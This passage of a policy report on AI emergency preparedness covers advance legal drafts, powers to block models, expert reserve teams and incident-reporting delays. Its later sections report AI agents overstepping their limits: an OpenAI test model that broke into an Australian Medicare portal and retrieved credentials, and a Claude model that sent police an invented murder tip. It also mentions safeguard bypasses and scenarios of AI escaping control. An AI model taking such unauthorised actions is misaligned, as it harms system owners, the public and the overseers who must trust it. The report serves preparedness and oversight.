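| Draft bill or treaty | Agreement, a vote, often ratification | Refrigerant amendment, Kigali 2016 | Seven years from first proposal to adoption |
| Dormant power | A declaration | American hospital waivers, 2020 | Same day |
| Standing emergency procedure | An application, evidence, a decision on each product | First American Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | About three weeks from application |
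| Pre-approved protocol | Local annexes, staff, supplies | PARTNERS treatment trial, 2024 and 2026 | Three weeks, then six and a half |

The times start from different events, so they are not a ranking.

A draft has no force until people vote for it. The best-known example concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer but are themselves powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius, followed by the United States, Canada and Mexico, proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty. Countries adopted the change in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. Chatham House, a London research institute, credits the existing draft with speeding up the agreement once it became politically possible. That is plausible, but adoption still took seven years, and negotiators had to rework the draft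 at the end. The final text gave India, Pakistan and several Gulf states until 2028 to stop increasing their use of HFCs, four years longer than China.

Emergency powers enacted in advance can be used without a new vote. In 2002 Congress allowed the health secretary to waive certain rules for hospitals, including the 25-bed limit on some small rural ones, once two declarations were in force. For Covid-19, the secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, and the president declared a national emergency on 13 March. The secretary issued waivers within hours of the second declaration, but it had come six weeks after the first.

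A standing emergency procedure gives officials criteria and staff in advance, though they still have to judge each case. Emergency use authorisation, which Congress created in 2004, lets the FDA permit the use of an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency. The FDA must find that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. The FDA authorised Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine 21 days after the company applied on 20 November 2020, and Moderna's 18 days after its application. The FDA's normal target is at least six months, even for a priority review.

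The lower standard of evidence also leads to some mistaken authorisations. The FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 in March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation 11 weeks later, when the drug looked unlikely to work. The procedure also delayed some testing. Hospital laboratories could ordinarily use their own tests without the FDA's permission, but the emergency declaration required them to get authorisation for Covid-19 tests. The FDA relaxed this rule only on 29 February 2020, after several weeks in which the country had very few tests.

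A pre-approved protocol is the most complete form of advance drafting, because the people who will carry it out have already agreed what to do. PARTNERS is a trial of treatments for Ebola, Marburg and other filoviruses. Researchers finalised its core protocol at a WHO workshop in Kampala in February 2024, according to IPPS. Marburg broke out in Rwanda that September, and the trial was enrolling patients within three weeks of the outbreak's declaration. For the Bundibugyo virus emergency in 2026, the organisers added three annexes, covering the virus, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The first patient joined on 2 July, about six and a half weeks after the international emergency declaration.

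The core protocol sets out how to compare treatments, and doctors can add or drop a drug without setting up a new trial. In the Bundibugyo version, patients are randomly assigned to receive an antibody treatment or not, and separately to receive the antiviral remdesivir or not. The main measure is deaths within 28 days. No earlier trial had enrolled Bundibugyo patients for treatment, because previous outbreaks were too small and short to set one up. The first vaccine efficacy trial of the same outbreak opened three months after the treatment trial. The treatment trial started sooner partly because its drugs already existed in a usable form, but also because its organisers did not have to negotiate its design in the middle of a war.

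The same four forms apply to the earlier example of cloned-voice fraud. A bill to suspend voice identification in banking is a draft, which becomes a dormant power once it is enacted with a loss threshold. The banking regulator could add a standing procedure for approving replacement identity checks within days. Each bank could agree a protocol for which customers it will move first and what its call-centre staff will tell them. If parliament only enacts the power, regulators may be able to switch off voice identification the same day, but customers may wait weeks for another way into their accounts.

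### What governments have prepared for AI

Most legal preparation for AI emergencies consists of drafts, guidance and proposals. Chatham House argues for "off-the-shelf" agreements, which states negotiate in calm times and adopt when a crisis creates the political will. It sets three conditions:

- States must settle the core in advance, including the main obligations, the wording and the general approach to compliance.
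- The text must be adjustable, with modules that negotiators can match to the sector and actors involved, and a way to amend it later.
- Those who implement it must be ready to use enforcement bodies that already exist.

The HFC amendment met the third condition easily because the Montreal Protocol already had reporting rules, a compliance committee and a fund for poorer countries. AI has no comparable treaty. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators, and Chatham House suggests extending its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. That could help regulators share information quickly, but the Board can't legally bind its members.

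Chatham House also recommends leaving difficult questions about enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until states bring the agreement into force. This makes a draft easier to finish but less useful in a crisis, because those questions are the most likely to delay agreement. For example, the timetables that divided countries at Kigali were a form of burden-sharing. Drafters could at least write two or three alternative answers to each question for ministers to choose between.

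China has gone furthest at the national level. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area that needs public monitoring and prevention. This makes AI emergencies an official responsibility, but doesn't by itself specify what a data centre operator should switch off. Guidelines issued that September for generative AI services define ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four phases from prevention to recovery. Yet Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped, because Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend requiring developers to commit in advance to specific safeguards for models that cross a danger threshold.

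Australia plans to fit AI into its broader crisis framework. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), an article from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that the closest existing category, cyber incidents, is a poor match. The framework defines these as events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon may affect none of these. Treating it as a cyber incident could put the wrong minister in charge and bring in the wrong experts. The article proposes a separate plan that settles who can authorise each response, such as restricting access to a model or rolling back a service. Planners would also have to work out what else stops when an AI system embedded in an essential service goes offline.

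The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, says the United States has no federal plan for an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. It works with federal and state officials and their European counterparts to test how well existing AI laws would work in a national security crisis. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended such plans, based on scenarios in which an AI system escapes control, a foreign power steals a model, or users get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It also recommended clearer rules about which agency does what.

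The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. It found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but emergency response and cross-border exercises were among the clearest weaknesses. AI safety offices are evidently much more common than worked-out procedures for them to follow.

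### An old power used on a new problem

A government that lacks a suitable law may use an existing one in a new way, as the American government did in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without the department's approval. Congress wrote that law to control transfers of sensitive goods and technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of it.

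The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found that the model could give users information about weaknesses in websites. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic described the flaw as narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans.

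By 27 June the models were available again for limited use, after Anthropic had addressed the risks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and it restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

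The government's order led to a worldwide shutdown in about a day, faster than any bill could have passed. But the power was badly suited to the problem, because a rule about foreigners forced a company with anonymous users around the world to either break the rule or cut off everyone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that nobody could have foreseen the order, that its legal basis was doubtful, and that the public learned of it from Anthropic instead of the government. It also pointed out that other companies sold models with advanced cyber capabilities and had received no such letter. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes two other critics, who predicted that companies would delay new models if the government could act this way without explanation.

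The case against preparing a dedicated power has been weaker since June. A government that feels threatened will use whatever law it has, and a law drafted for the purpose can at least include limits.

### Two bills for blocking a model

Two American texts would create a dedicated power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Anthropic circulated its own draft to a small number of congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. (Senate negotiators were working on a power to block unsafe models too, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.)

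The two texts define the danger in much the same way, as an imminent threat that a model will cause about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through routes such as weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control. The main difference is when a judge becomes involved.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model by order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

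Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who check the model, Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

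Suppose that a review takes equally long under either bill. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the daily harm if a dangerous model stays available, and D the daily cost of blocking a model. Acting first and reviewing afterwards is better when

p·H > (1 − p)·D

If H is twenty times D, the government should act first whenever p is above about 5%. In these terms, Calvin's complaint is that the court would have to weigh D but not H. That isn't quite fair, because the court would weigh D only after finding a risk of very large harm. Still, a procedure that starts with a contested hearing is probably too slow for a threat that can do most of its damage within a week. One compromise would let a judge grant a temporary order within a day, as federal judges already do in other urgent cases, and hold the full hearing later.

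Critics also objected that evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding audits. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. But Hashim found some parts better than the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security and on AI systems that do AI research.

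Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. Besides the June shutdown, it had fought the Defense Department over being labelled a supply chain risk. A federal judge granted it a preliminary injunction in that dispute in March, as LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought the company had come to fear enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

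After the criticism, Anthropic called the part of its bill that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and told lawmakers it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, explained that policymakers had asked what the company's ideas would look like as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft circulated this way becomes the starting point for negotiation. That matters more for a draft held in reserve, because lawmakers may have time to read only one in an emergency. The leak helped by exposing the draft to hostile readers months before anyone might have needed it. Governments that commission drafts should publish them for the same reason.

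### What upkeep costs

Keeping legal measures in reserve is cheap compared with keeping factories in reserve. The following estimate uses invented staffing levels and, as before, $250,000 per person per year. Suppose three people spend six months drafting one emergency measure, at a cost of $375,000. They consult 30 companies, agencies and civil society groups, and each spends ten working days on the text at $1,000 a day, which adds $300,000. Each year after that, two people spend two months revising the measure, and the same 30 organisations spend three days each. Development costs $675,000, and holding the measure costs about $173,000 a year. Ten such measures would cost about $1.7 million a year to hold, roughly 1% of the budget of EU FAB, the European network of reserved vaccine plants.

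Keeping a draft is easy to justify by the earlier formula for comparing shelving with waiting. For example, a fraud might cost $200 million a month and have a 5% chance of arriving each year. Even if the draft has only a 50% chance of fitting that fraud, it is worth keeping if it would save at least a day and a half. If the yearly chance were 0.2%, the draft would have to save about a month.

The yearly revision is essential because legal texts also lapse or become outdated. An American bill lapses if it hasn't passed by the end of the Congress in which it was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as still with House committees, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless it passes by early January 2027. Reintroducing a bill takes little work, but enacted definitions are harder to replace. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.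 Officials could raise that threshold by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the emergency power won't cover them until Congress amends the law. Anthropic's draft would be even more rigid because it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

Consultation is the easiest item to cut, but cutting it would probably do the most harm. Lawyers can update a definition on their own, but they need a bank to tell them that suspending voice identification would lock out customers who can't use a mobile app.

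### Fit and abuse

Sceptics of advance drafting object that the next crisis won't resemble the one in the draft, and that governments will be tempted to misuse ready-made powers. Drafters can easily answer either objection alone, but the obvious answers conflict, because wording broad enough to fit more emergencies also gives governments more pretexts for using the powers.

In the fraud example, a power that saves one month prevents an expected $5 million of losses a year. But if there is also a 5% chance each year that a government misuses it, at a cost of $100 million to wrongly restricted firms and their customers, misuse costs an expected $5 million a year too. That is about twenty times the cost of drafting and upkeep, and the power is no longer worth having. Broader wording might raise the chance of a good fit from 50% to 70%, which is worth another $2 million a year, but if it also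 doubled the chance of misuse, it would add $5 million a year in expected costs.

Modular drafting is the best way around this conflict. PARTNERS kept its core fixed and added annexes for each virus and country, and the same structure suits emergency powers. The core would set out who decides, on what evidence and for how long, and how to appeal. Annexes would list the permitted measures for each kind of threat, such as suspending one method of identification or restricting one function of a model. Officials facing an unforeseen threat could write a new annex in days and ask the legislature to confirm it within weeks, without gaining a general power to act as they see fit. This structure doesn't remove all delay, since the Bundibugyo annexes still needed approval before the first patient could join.

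Expiry dates limit the damage from a misused power. If an automatic end date halved the cost of each misuse in the example, the original narrow power would again be worth having, with benefits of $5 million against costs of about $2.7 million. But an end date does little if the power is easy to renew. A national emergency in the United States lapses unless the president renews it each year, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which drew on some earlier proposals, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire in 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The FRONTIER Act is stricter because it requires a new finding every 90 days, but the same official would make each finding. A vote by the legislature after the second renewal would be a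 stronger check.

Chatham House wants emergency powers over AI to take effect automatically under conditions set in advance, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. The March injunction suggests that courts can correct an abuse within weeks, but a company that depends on the government for contracts or export licences may prefer to settle. A law can also require the government to publish each order and its reasons within a few days, with secret technical details removed. Publication costs almost nothing and helps people outside the case, such as the customers who lost Fable 5 in June.

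These safeguards are easier to agree on before an emergency, when political parties don't know whether they will be in office and companies don't know whose model will be blocked first. This is a better reason to draft powers in advance than the weeks it saves. Legislators who write a power during a crisis are likely to write it broadly, and the people it restricts will have little time to object.

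## Standby expert teams

A government with the legal power to block an AI model still needs people who can work out which model is causing harm and how to stop it. It can employ them full time, enrol reservists who have other jobs, or pay companies for priority access to their staff. A full-time employee costs far more to keep than a reservist or a contractor, but is much more likely to be available when an emergency starts.

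### A full-time core

Full-time staff can start work within hours, and they practise together all year. At the $250,000 per person per year assumed earlier, a team of twenty costs $5 million a year, and some will always be away. In 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had 15 posts for helping national cyber-response teams work together. After leave, part-time work and other absences, it had the equivalent of 11.3 full-time staff, or 75% of the 15, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026).

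Governments can also cut a core team quickly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates American disaster relief, lost about 17% of its workforce in fiscal 2025 after encouraging employees to leave and dismissing many who were new or recently promoted. According to Government Executive's *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response* (2026), the Government Accountability Office found that the agency had not assessed how the cuts would affect its disaster response. A core team that does useful work between emergencies, such as testing new AI models, is probably easier to defend in a budget round.

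### Reservists with other jobs

The National Disaster Medical System is the main American reserve of medical staff. Its doctors, nurses and paramedics have ordinary jobs, and ASPR, the agency that also runs the national stockpile, calls them up as temporary federal employees. A Disaster Medical Assistance Team deploys with 35 people, but ASPR gives each team 85 posts so that enough members will be available.

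When GAO audited the system in 2020, most of the teams were far from full. The 57 medical assistance teams had 2,703 members instead of the planned 4,845, or about 47 each instead of 85. That was enough to fill about 32 teams. If 35 out of every 85 members can come, the average team could send fewer than 20 people. Hiring was slow even under a fast-track power. Of the 1,447 people who had accepted jobs that way, 163 were still waiting to start in March 2020, some more than 16 months after their offers.

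Before deployment, members must take seven online courses on preparedness, many of which they take only once in their career. ASPR's officials thought in-person training was more useful, but ASPR had to pay for everyone's time and travel. In 2019 it ran the basic hands-on course for medical teams six times with 42 places each, enough for about 9% of the members. The feedback survey didn't measure whether the training worked, so ASPR would learn that a nurse couldn't put on protective equipment safely only after the nurse reached an outbreak.

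The system's record is mixed. In 2017 a series of hurricanes left it short of responders, and the Defense Department had to provide medical care. By 27 March 2020 it had sent out about 1,200 people for Covid-19, roughly a third of the number enrolled the previous December.

The American Nuclear Emergency Support Team draws on scientists and engineers from the government's nuclear weapons laboratories, who help to find and disarm stolen or improvised nuclear devices. Their ordinary work keeps their skills fresh and already requires a high security clearance, so the reserve spends almost nothing on either. The Support Team's regional radiation teams aim to set out within about four hours of a call. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada. Members of the Support Team had known for weeks that it was coming down, and they arrived within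 about a day.

Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit costs even less per member, because its members are unpaid volunteers. It is part of the Defence League, a national volunteer force, and grew out of the response to the 2007 cyberattacks, when specialists from private companies helped the authorities keep services running. The state pays for training and a small permanent staff. The difficulty is that many of the volunteers work for likely targets of the next attack, such as banks and telephone companies.

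### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) provides for a reserve of private security companies that help after a major cyberattack. Member states, EU institutions and some associated countries can request its help (ENISA, *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*). The reserve has 47 providers, all of which have passed a check on who ultimately controls them, according to Poireault (2026), in *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*. Ukraine gained access in June 2026, after Moldova.

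The EU Cybersecurity Reserve has a budget of €36 million over three years, or €12 million a year, according to CADE's *ENISA to manage the new EU cybersecurity reserve*. If an expert costs €2,000 a day (a guess), that pays for 6,000 days of work a year, or about 222 for each of the 27 member states. In an attack on the whole EU, fifty responders per country would use up the year's budget in less than five days. A country attacked alone could use the other countries' shares as well.

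In a quiet year, the EU can convert unused services into preparedness work, so the money isn't wasted. This should also keep the companies' engineers familiar with the organisations they may have to help. But if an attack came late in the year, the service days might already be used up, so ENISA should hold some back until the contract period ends.

ENISA has to answer a member state's request within 48 hours, but the engineers can arrive later, and there is little evidence yet of how long they take. ENISA lists "cyber reserve deployment activities with Moldova" among its work for 2025. That phrase could cover preparation as well as help during an attack. According to the European Commission, the Cyber Europe 2026 exercise, which simulated attacks on transport networks, also tested the Reserve.

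### From a roster to usable strength

The number of names on a roster says little about how many people will turn up able to do the work. A better estimate is

U = N × a × c × s

where U is usable strength, N is the number of names, a is the share who are available, c is the share of those who are current in their skills, and s is the share of those who also have the necessary security clearance. Each share has to be measured among the people who passed the previous test. Otherwise the formula subtracts someone who is both busy and out of practice twice.

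Suppose a government has 200 reservists for AI incidents. Half are available, 70% of those have up-to-date skills, and 60% of those are cleared. That leaves 42 people. If they work around the clock in three shifts, 14 are on duty at any moment.

FEMA's experience suggests that availability can be much lower than half. The agency sorts its permanent and on-call disaster staff into cadres. When Hurricane Maria struck in 2017, 18 of the 23 cadres had a quarter or less of their staff available to deploy, according to the trade publication HSToday's account of GAO's findings. In some cases as many as 48% of employees declined to go, which officials attributed to burnout and harsh conditions. Staff in 14 focus groups also told GAO that colleagues listed as qualified in FEMA's records sometimes lacked the skills for their jobs.

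At 25% availability, the 200 reservists provide only 21 people. The table compares the reserve with a full-time core and with one client's retainer from the earlier security firm example. A reservist is assumed to cost $15,000 a year, which covers ten days' training at $1,000 a day and $5,000 for travel and administration. The core has the same attendance as ENISA's team, and all its members are trained and cleared.

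| Design | Yearly cost | Usable in a local emergency | Usable in a wide emergency | Cost per usable person in a wide emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 full-time staff | $5 million | 15 | 15 | $333,000 |
| 200 reservists | $3 million | 42 | 21 | $143,000 |
| Retainer for ten engineers | $125,000 | 10 | 2 or 3 | $50,000 |

The retainer looks cheap, but a government can't buy much more help this way because the firm has only 100 engineers and dozens of other clients will be calling. Full-time staff are expensive, but they can start in the first hour and direct the reservists when they arrive. A small full-time core with a larger reserve therefore seems better than either alone.

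Extra money would do more good spent on clearing existing reservists than on recruiting new ones. By the same formula, raising the cleared share from 60% to 90% would add 21 usable people in a local emergency. If vetting costs $10,000 a person, clearing the extra 60 reservists would cost $600,000 once, plus occasional renewals. Adding the same 21 people by recruitment would mean enrolling another 100 reservists, at a cost of $1.5 million a year.

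### When several rosters list the same people

Reservists are most useful when an emergency is too big for the permanent staff, which is also when their regular employers need them most. A nurse who belongs to a disaster medical team may already be treating victims at her own hospital. Moving her to a federal team helps only if patients elsewhere need her more.

ASPR's target of 6,290 members for the medical system did not account for this. Officials had multiplied the number of teams by the number of posts in each, without estimating how many responders a nationwide epidemic or several simultaneous disasters would require. The United States also has the Medical Reserve Corps, about 700 local units of volunteers, and nothing prevents an emergency planner from counting the same nurse in a hospital, a federal team and a local unit. In 2025 GAO warned that the health department might have incomplete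 information about the Corps because it did not ensure that the data was updated regularly.

This can greatly reduce the number of experts available. For example, a country might have three cyber and AI rosters with 100 names each. If 40 people are on two of them and 10 are on all three, the 300 names belong to 240 people. If 60% of those people work for banks, cloud companies and AI developers that would themselves be under attack, 96 are left. Applying the earlier shares for skills and clearance leaves 40, before subtracting anyone who is ill or declines to come.

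A shared register that gives each person one primary duty would fix the double counting at little cost. Employers' claims on their staff are harder to deal with. As with retainers, it helps to choose people whose usual work can wait, such as university researchers, and to sign release agreements with their employers in advance. Recruiting abroad also helps, unless the emergency is international.

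### Who could diagnose an AI incident

The first signs of a serious AI incident may look like an ordinary outage or break-in. Suppose an AI agent has copied itself onto rented computers and is defrauding bank customers. Investigators would have to find out that an AI system is involved, identify the model, trace every copy and work out how to stop the copies without shutting down anything important.

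The developer knows the model best and can find and close the agent's account if the agent is using the developer's service. If someone has downloaded a freely available model and is running it elsewhere, the developer has no such records. The cloud provider knows which customer is renting the machines and can switch them off, but may not know what is running on them. A national AI security institute that has tested the model can judge whether the behaviour is new, but it doesn't have the developer's records and can't switch off the cloud provider's machines.

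Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, a republication of the Strategist article discussed earlier, lists much the same groups as necessary for a diagnosis and notes that most of them have never dealt with Australia's emergency managers. Australia's critical infrastructure law also doesn't treat the computing behind frontier AI as a distinct source of risk, so the officials who can summon a power company within hours may have no established way to summon an AI company.

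The institutes are the natural candidates to bring these groups together, but they began as research and testing bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and is not a regulator. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models largely under voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements give institute staff access that other officials lack, but they don't put anyone in charge during an emergency. The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information about general-purpose models and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one, but it would still need experts to interpret the information.

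Chatham House recommends giving the institutes formal roles in crisis response and placing their staff closer to political leaders. It acknowledges that this would require settling rivalries with other agencies and securing lasting funding. Emergency duties could also crowd out research, although the institutes' testing is the kind of regular work that keeps responders in practice.

### What an allied team would need

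Chatham House also proposes rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries, hosted by the international network of AI institutes. They would advise governments and also do practical work, as WHO's outbreak teams do. Chatham House suggests starting with countries that already share intelligence, since their officials have some basis for trusting each other.

Such a team would need access to the developer's records, a secure place to run the model with its safety filters turned off, and a contact at each large cloud company who can act at night. It would also need clearances that every participating country accepts. Vetting can take months, so a government that starts it during an emergency will probably get its experts too late.

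The EU's experience shows that such arrangements take a long time even among close partners. Its auditors complained in September 2026 that national security laws limited what member states could share, and that national response teams and the EU's crisis network lacked formally defined roles. Muncaster (2026), in *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident*, reports that a planned alert system still had no common scheme for classifying information and that two of its hubs had not opened. At the time of the audit, the EU was also not vetting the organisations that received its cybersecurity funding. The ownership check on the Reserve's providers addresses part of that risk, but it covers companies, not individual engineers.

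Responders need legal protection as well. Members of the American medical system have the same liability and employment protections as permanent federal staff while they are deployed. An engineer whom a university lends to a foreign government may have neither. She could also break computer-crime or privacy laws by examining a company's systems without proper authority, even if a minister asked her to.

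These arrangements cost little compared with the reservists they make usable. If six countries each kept ten reservists at the rates assumed above, the team would cost $900,000 a year, plus $600,000 at the start to clear everyone. If all 60 had current skills, about 30 would be usable in a local emergency and 15 in a widespread one.

### Relying on the developers' staff

The main reason to use the developer's own engineers is speed. They know how they trained the model, have the tools to examine it and already know its records. An outsider might spend the first two days learning what the engineers could explain in an hour. When a dangerous model is still running, avoiding that delay matters more than getting an impartial report.

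But their findings can expose their employer to lawsuits or a government ban, and many of these engineers own its shares, so they may sincerely prefer to blame a careless customer. Anthropic may well have been right when it called the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards narrow, but a government couldn't have settled the question by asking only Anthropic's staff. Engineers from a rival company are no more neutral, since they might gain from a harsh verdict.

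The US National Transportation Safety Board lets an aircraft's manufacturer contribute engineers to an accident investigation, but excludes its lawyers and determines the probable cause itself. An AI response team could similarly let the developer's staff contain the incident immediately while outsiders take their own copy of the records, repeat the key tests and write the findings. The outsiders must understand the technology well enough to notice a missing record. Former AI lab employees are the best candidates, provided they have sold their shares.

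If a flaw affects thousands of customers, the developer will need all its engineers for its own repairs, and a government that has counted on borrowing twenty of them will have the same problem as with any other reservist.

### AI agents as reserve staff

AI agents could take over much of the software work. They can read millions of log entries, repeat a suspicious series of commands, and rebuild the source code of an unknown program, as hobbyists have done with video games. A government can start a hundred of them in minutes, and unlike reservists, they have no regular employer who might call them back. If agents did 70% of the work, the 21 reservists available in a wide emergency could handle a workload that would otherwise take 70 people.

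That is an upper limit, because someone has to check the agents' conclusions before a hospital or a bank acts on them. If checking took another 20% of the original hours, the 21 reservists could do the work of 42. Agents also can't do much to speed up the slowest steps, such as persuading a cloud company to open its records or getting a minister to accept responsibility for switching off a payment system.

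Agents can also fail in ways that human reservists don't. If they run on the model under investigation, they may share its flaw or help to hide it. Attackers can plant instructions in the files that agents read. A team that relies on one developer's model can lose all its agents at once, as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June. A response team should therefore have agents from at least two developers and keep an openly available model on its own computers as a backup. It should also get permission in advance for the agents to handle secret files.

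With those precautions, agents are a good substitute for extra analysts, who are the largest group on most rosters. A government could then keep fewer reservists and spend more on each, choosing people whom companies and ministers already trust and making sure they have security clearance and are free to come when called.

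## Triggers and readiness tests

Responding to a threat takes five steps. Someone detects the threat and notifies the people who can act, who then decide whether to activate a reserve. Start-up follows, which means assembling a team, making doses or adapting software. Delivery then brings the result to the people or systems it protects. Activation time covers only start-up and delivery. In the AI incidents of 2026 with public timelines, detection and notification alone took almost three months.

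### Twelve weeks to an unread email

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on skin medicines in Victoria, Australia. According to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, the model had trouble finding the figure and broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It ran commands and copied internal files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

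Emails tabled in parliament that November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, give the time each step took.

| Event | Date (Australian time) | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team records the breach | By 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 29 days |
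| The agency's staff notice the email | 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| They confirm the flaw | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | About 19 September | 4 days |

The whole sequence took about 92 days. If a national response team had then needed four days to start work, a team that could start within hours would have shortened the total by about 4%.

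Detection also involved some luck. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while rechecking old test runs after a separate incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face. Without that incident, OpenAI might have found the breach much later or not at all.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, but its staff checked this inbox only once a day, and the message waited longer than a daily check should allow. The agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

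OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account. Despite the extra weeks, the notice was still inaccurate. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by late September OpenAI was saying that the model had retrieved some. A short warning on the first day, with corrections later, would have served Australia better.

Anthropic was about as slow with a smaller incident. It had set one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions ruled out logging in and making purchases but not submitting forms. On 18 July the model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days later, by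 the dates in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Neither incident did much direct harm. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, and the Medicare agent is not known to have taken any patient records. But the portal's flaw stayed open for twelve weeks, and any attacker could have found it. An Australian government advisory, reported in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, warns that advanced AI is shortening attacks from days to hours. At $200 million a month, 83 days of silence in the cloned-voice example would cost about $545 million, more than the $400 million saved by cutting installation from three months to one.

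### What a reporting deadline can fix

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. If the New York deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 57 days after the breach instead of 83. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have heard by 27 August, 69 days after the breach.

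Neither law would have done this in practice. Developers report to state authorities, not to a foreign agency. California also defines critical incidents mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a break-in at a statistics portal probably wouldn't count.

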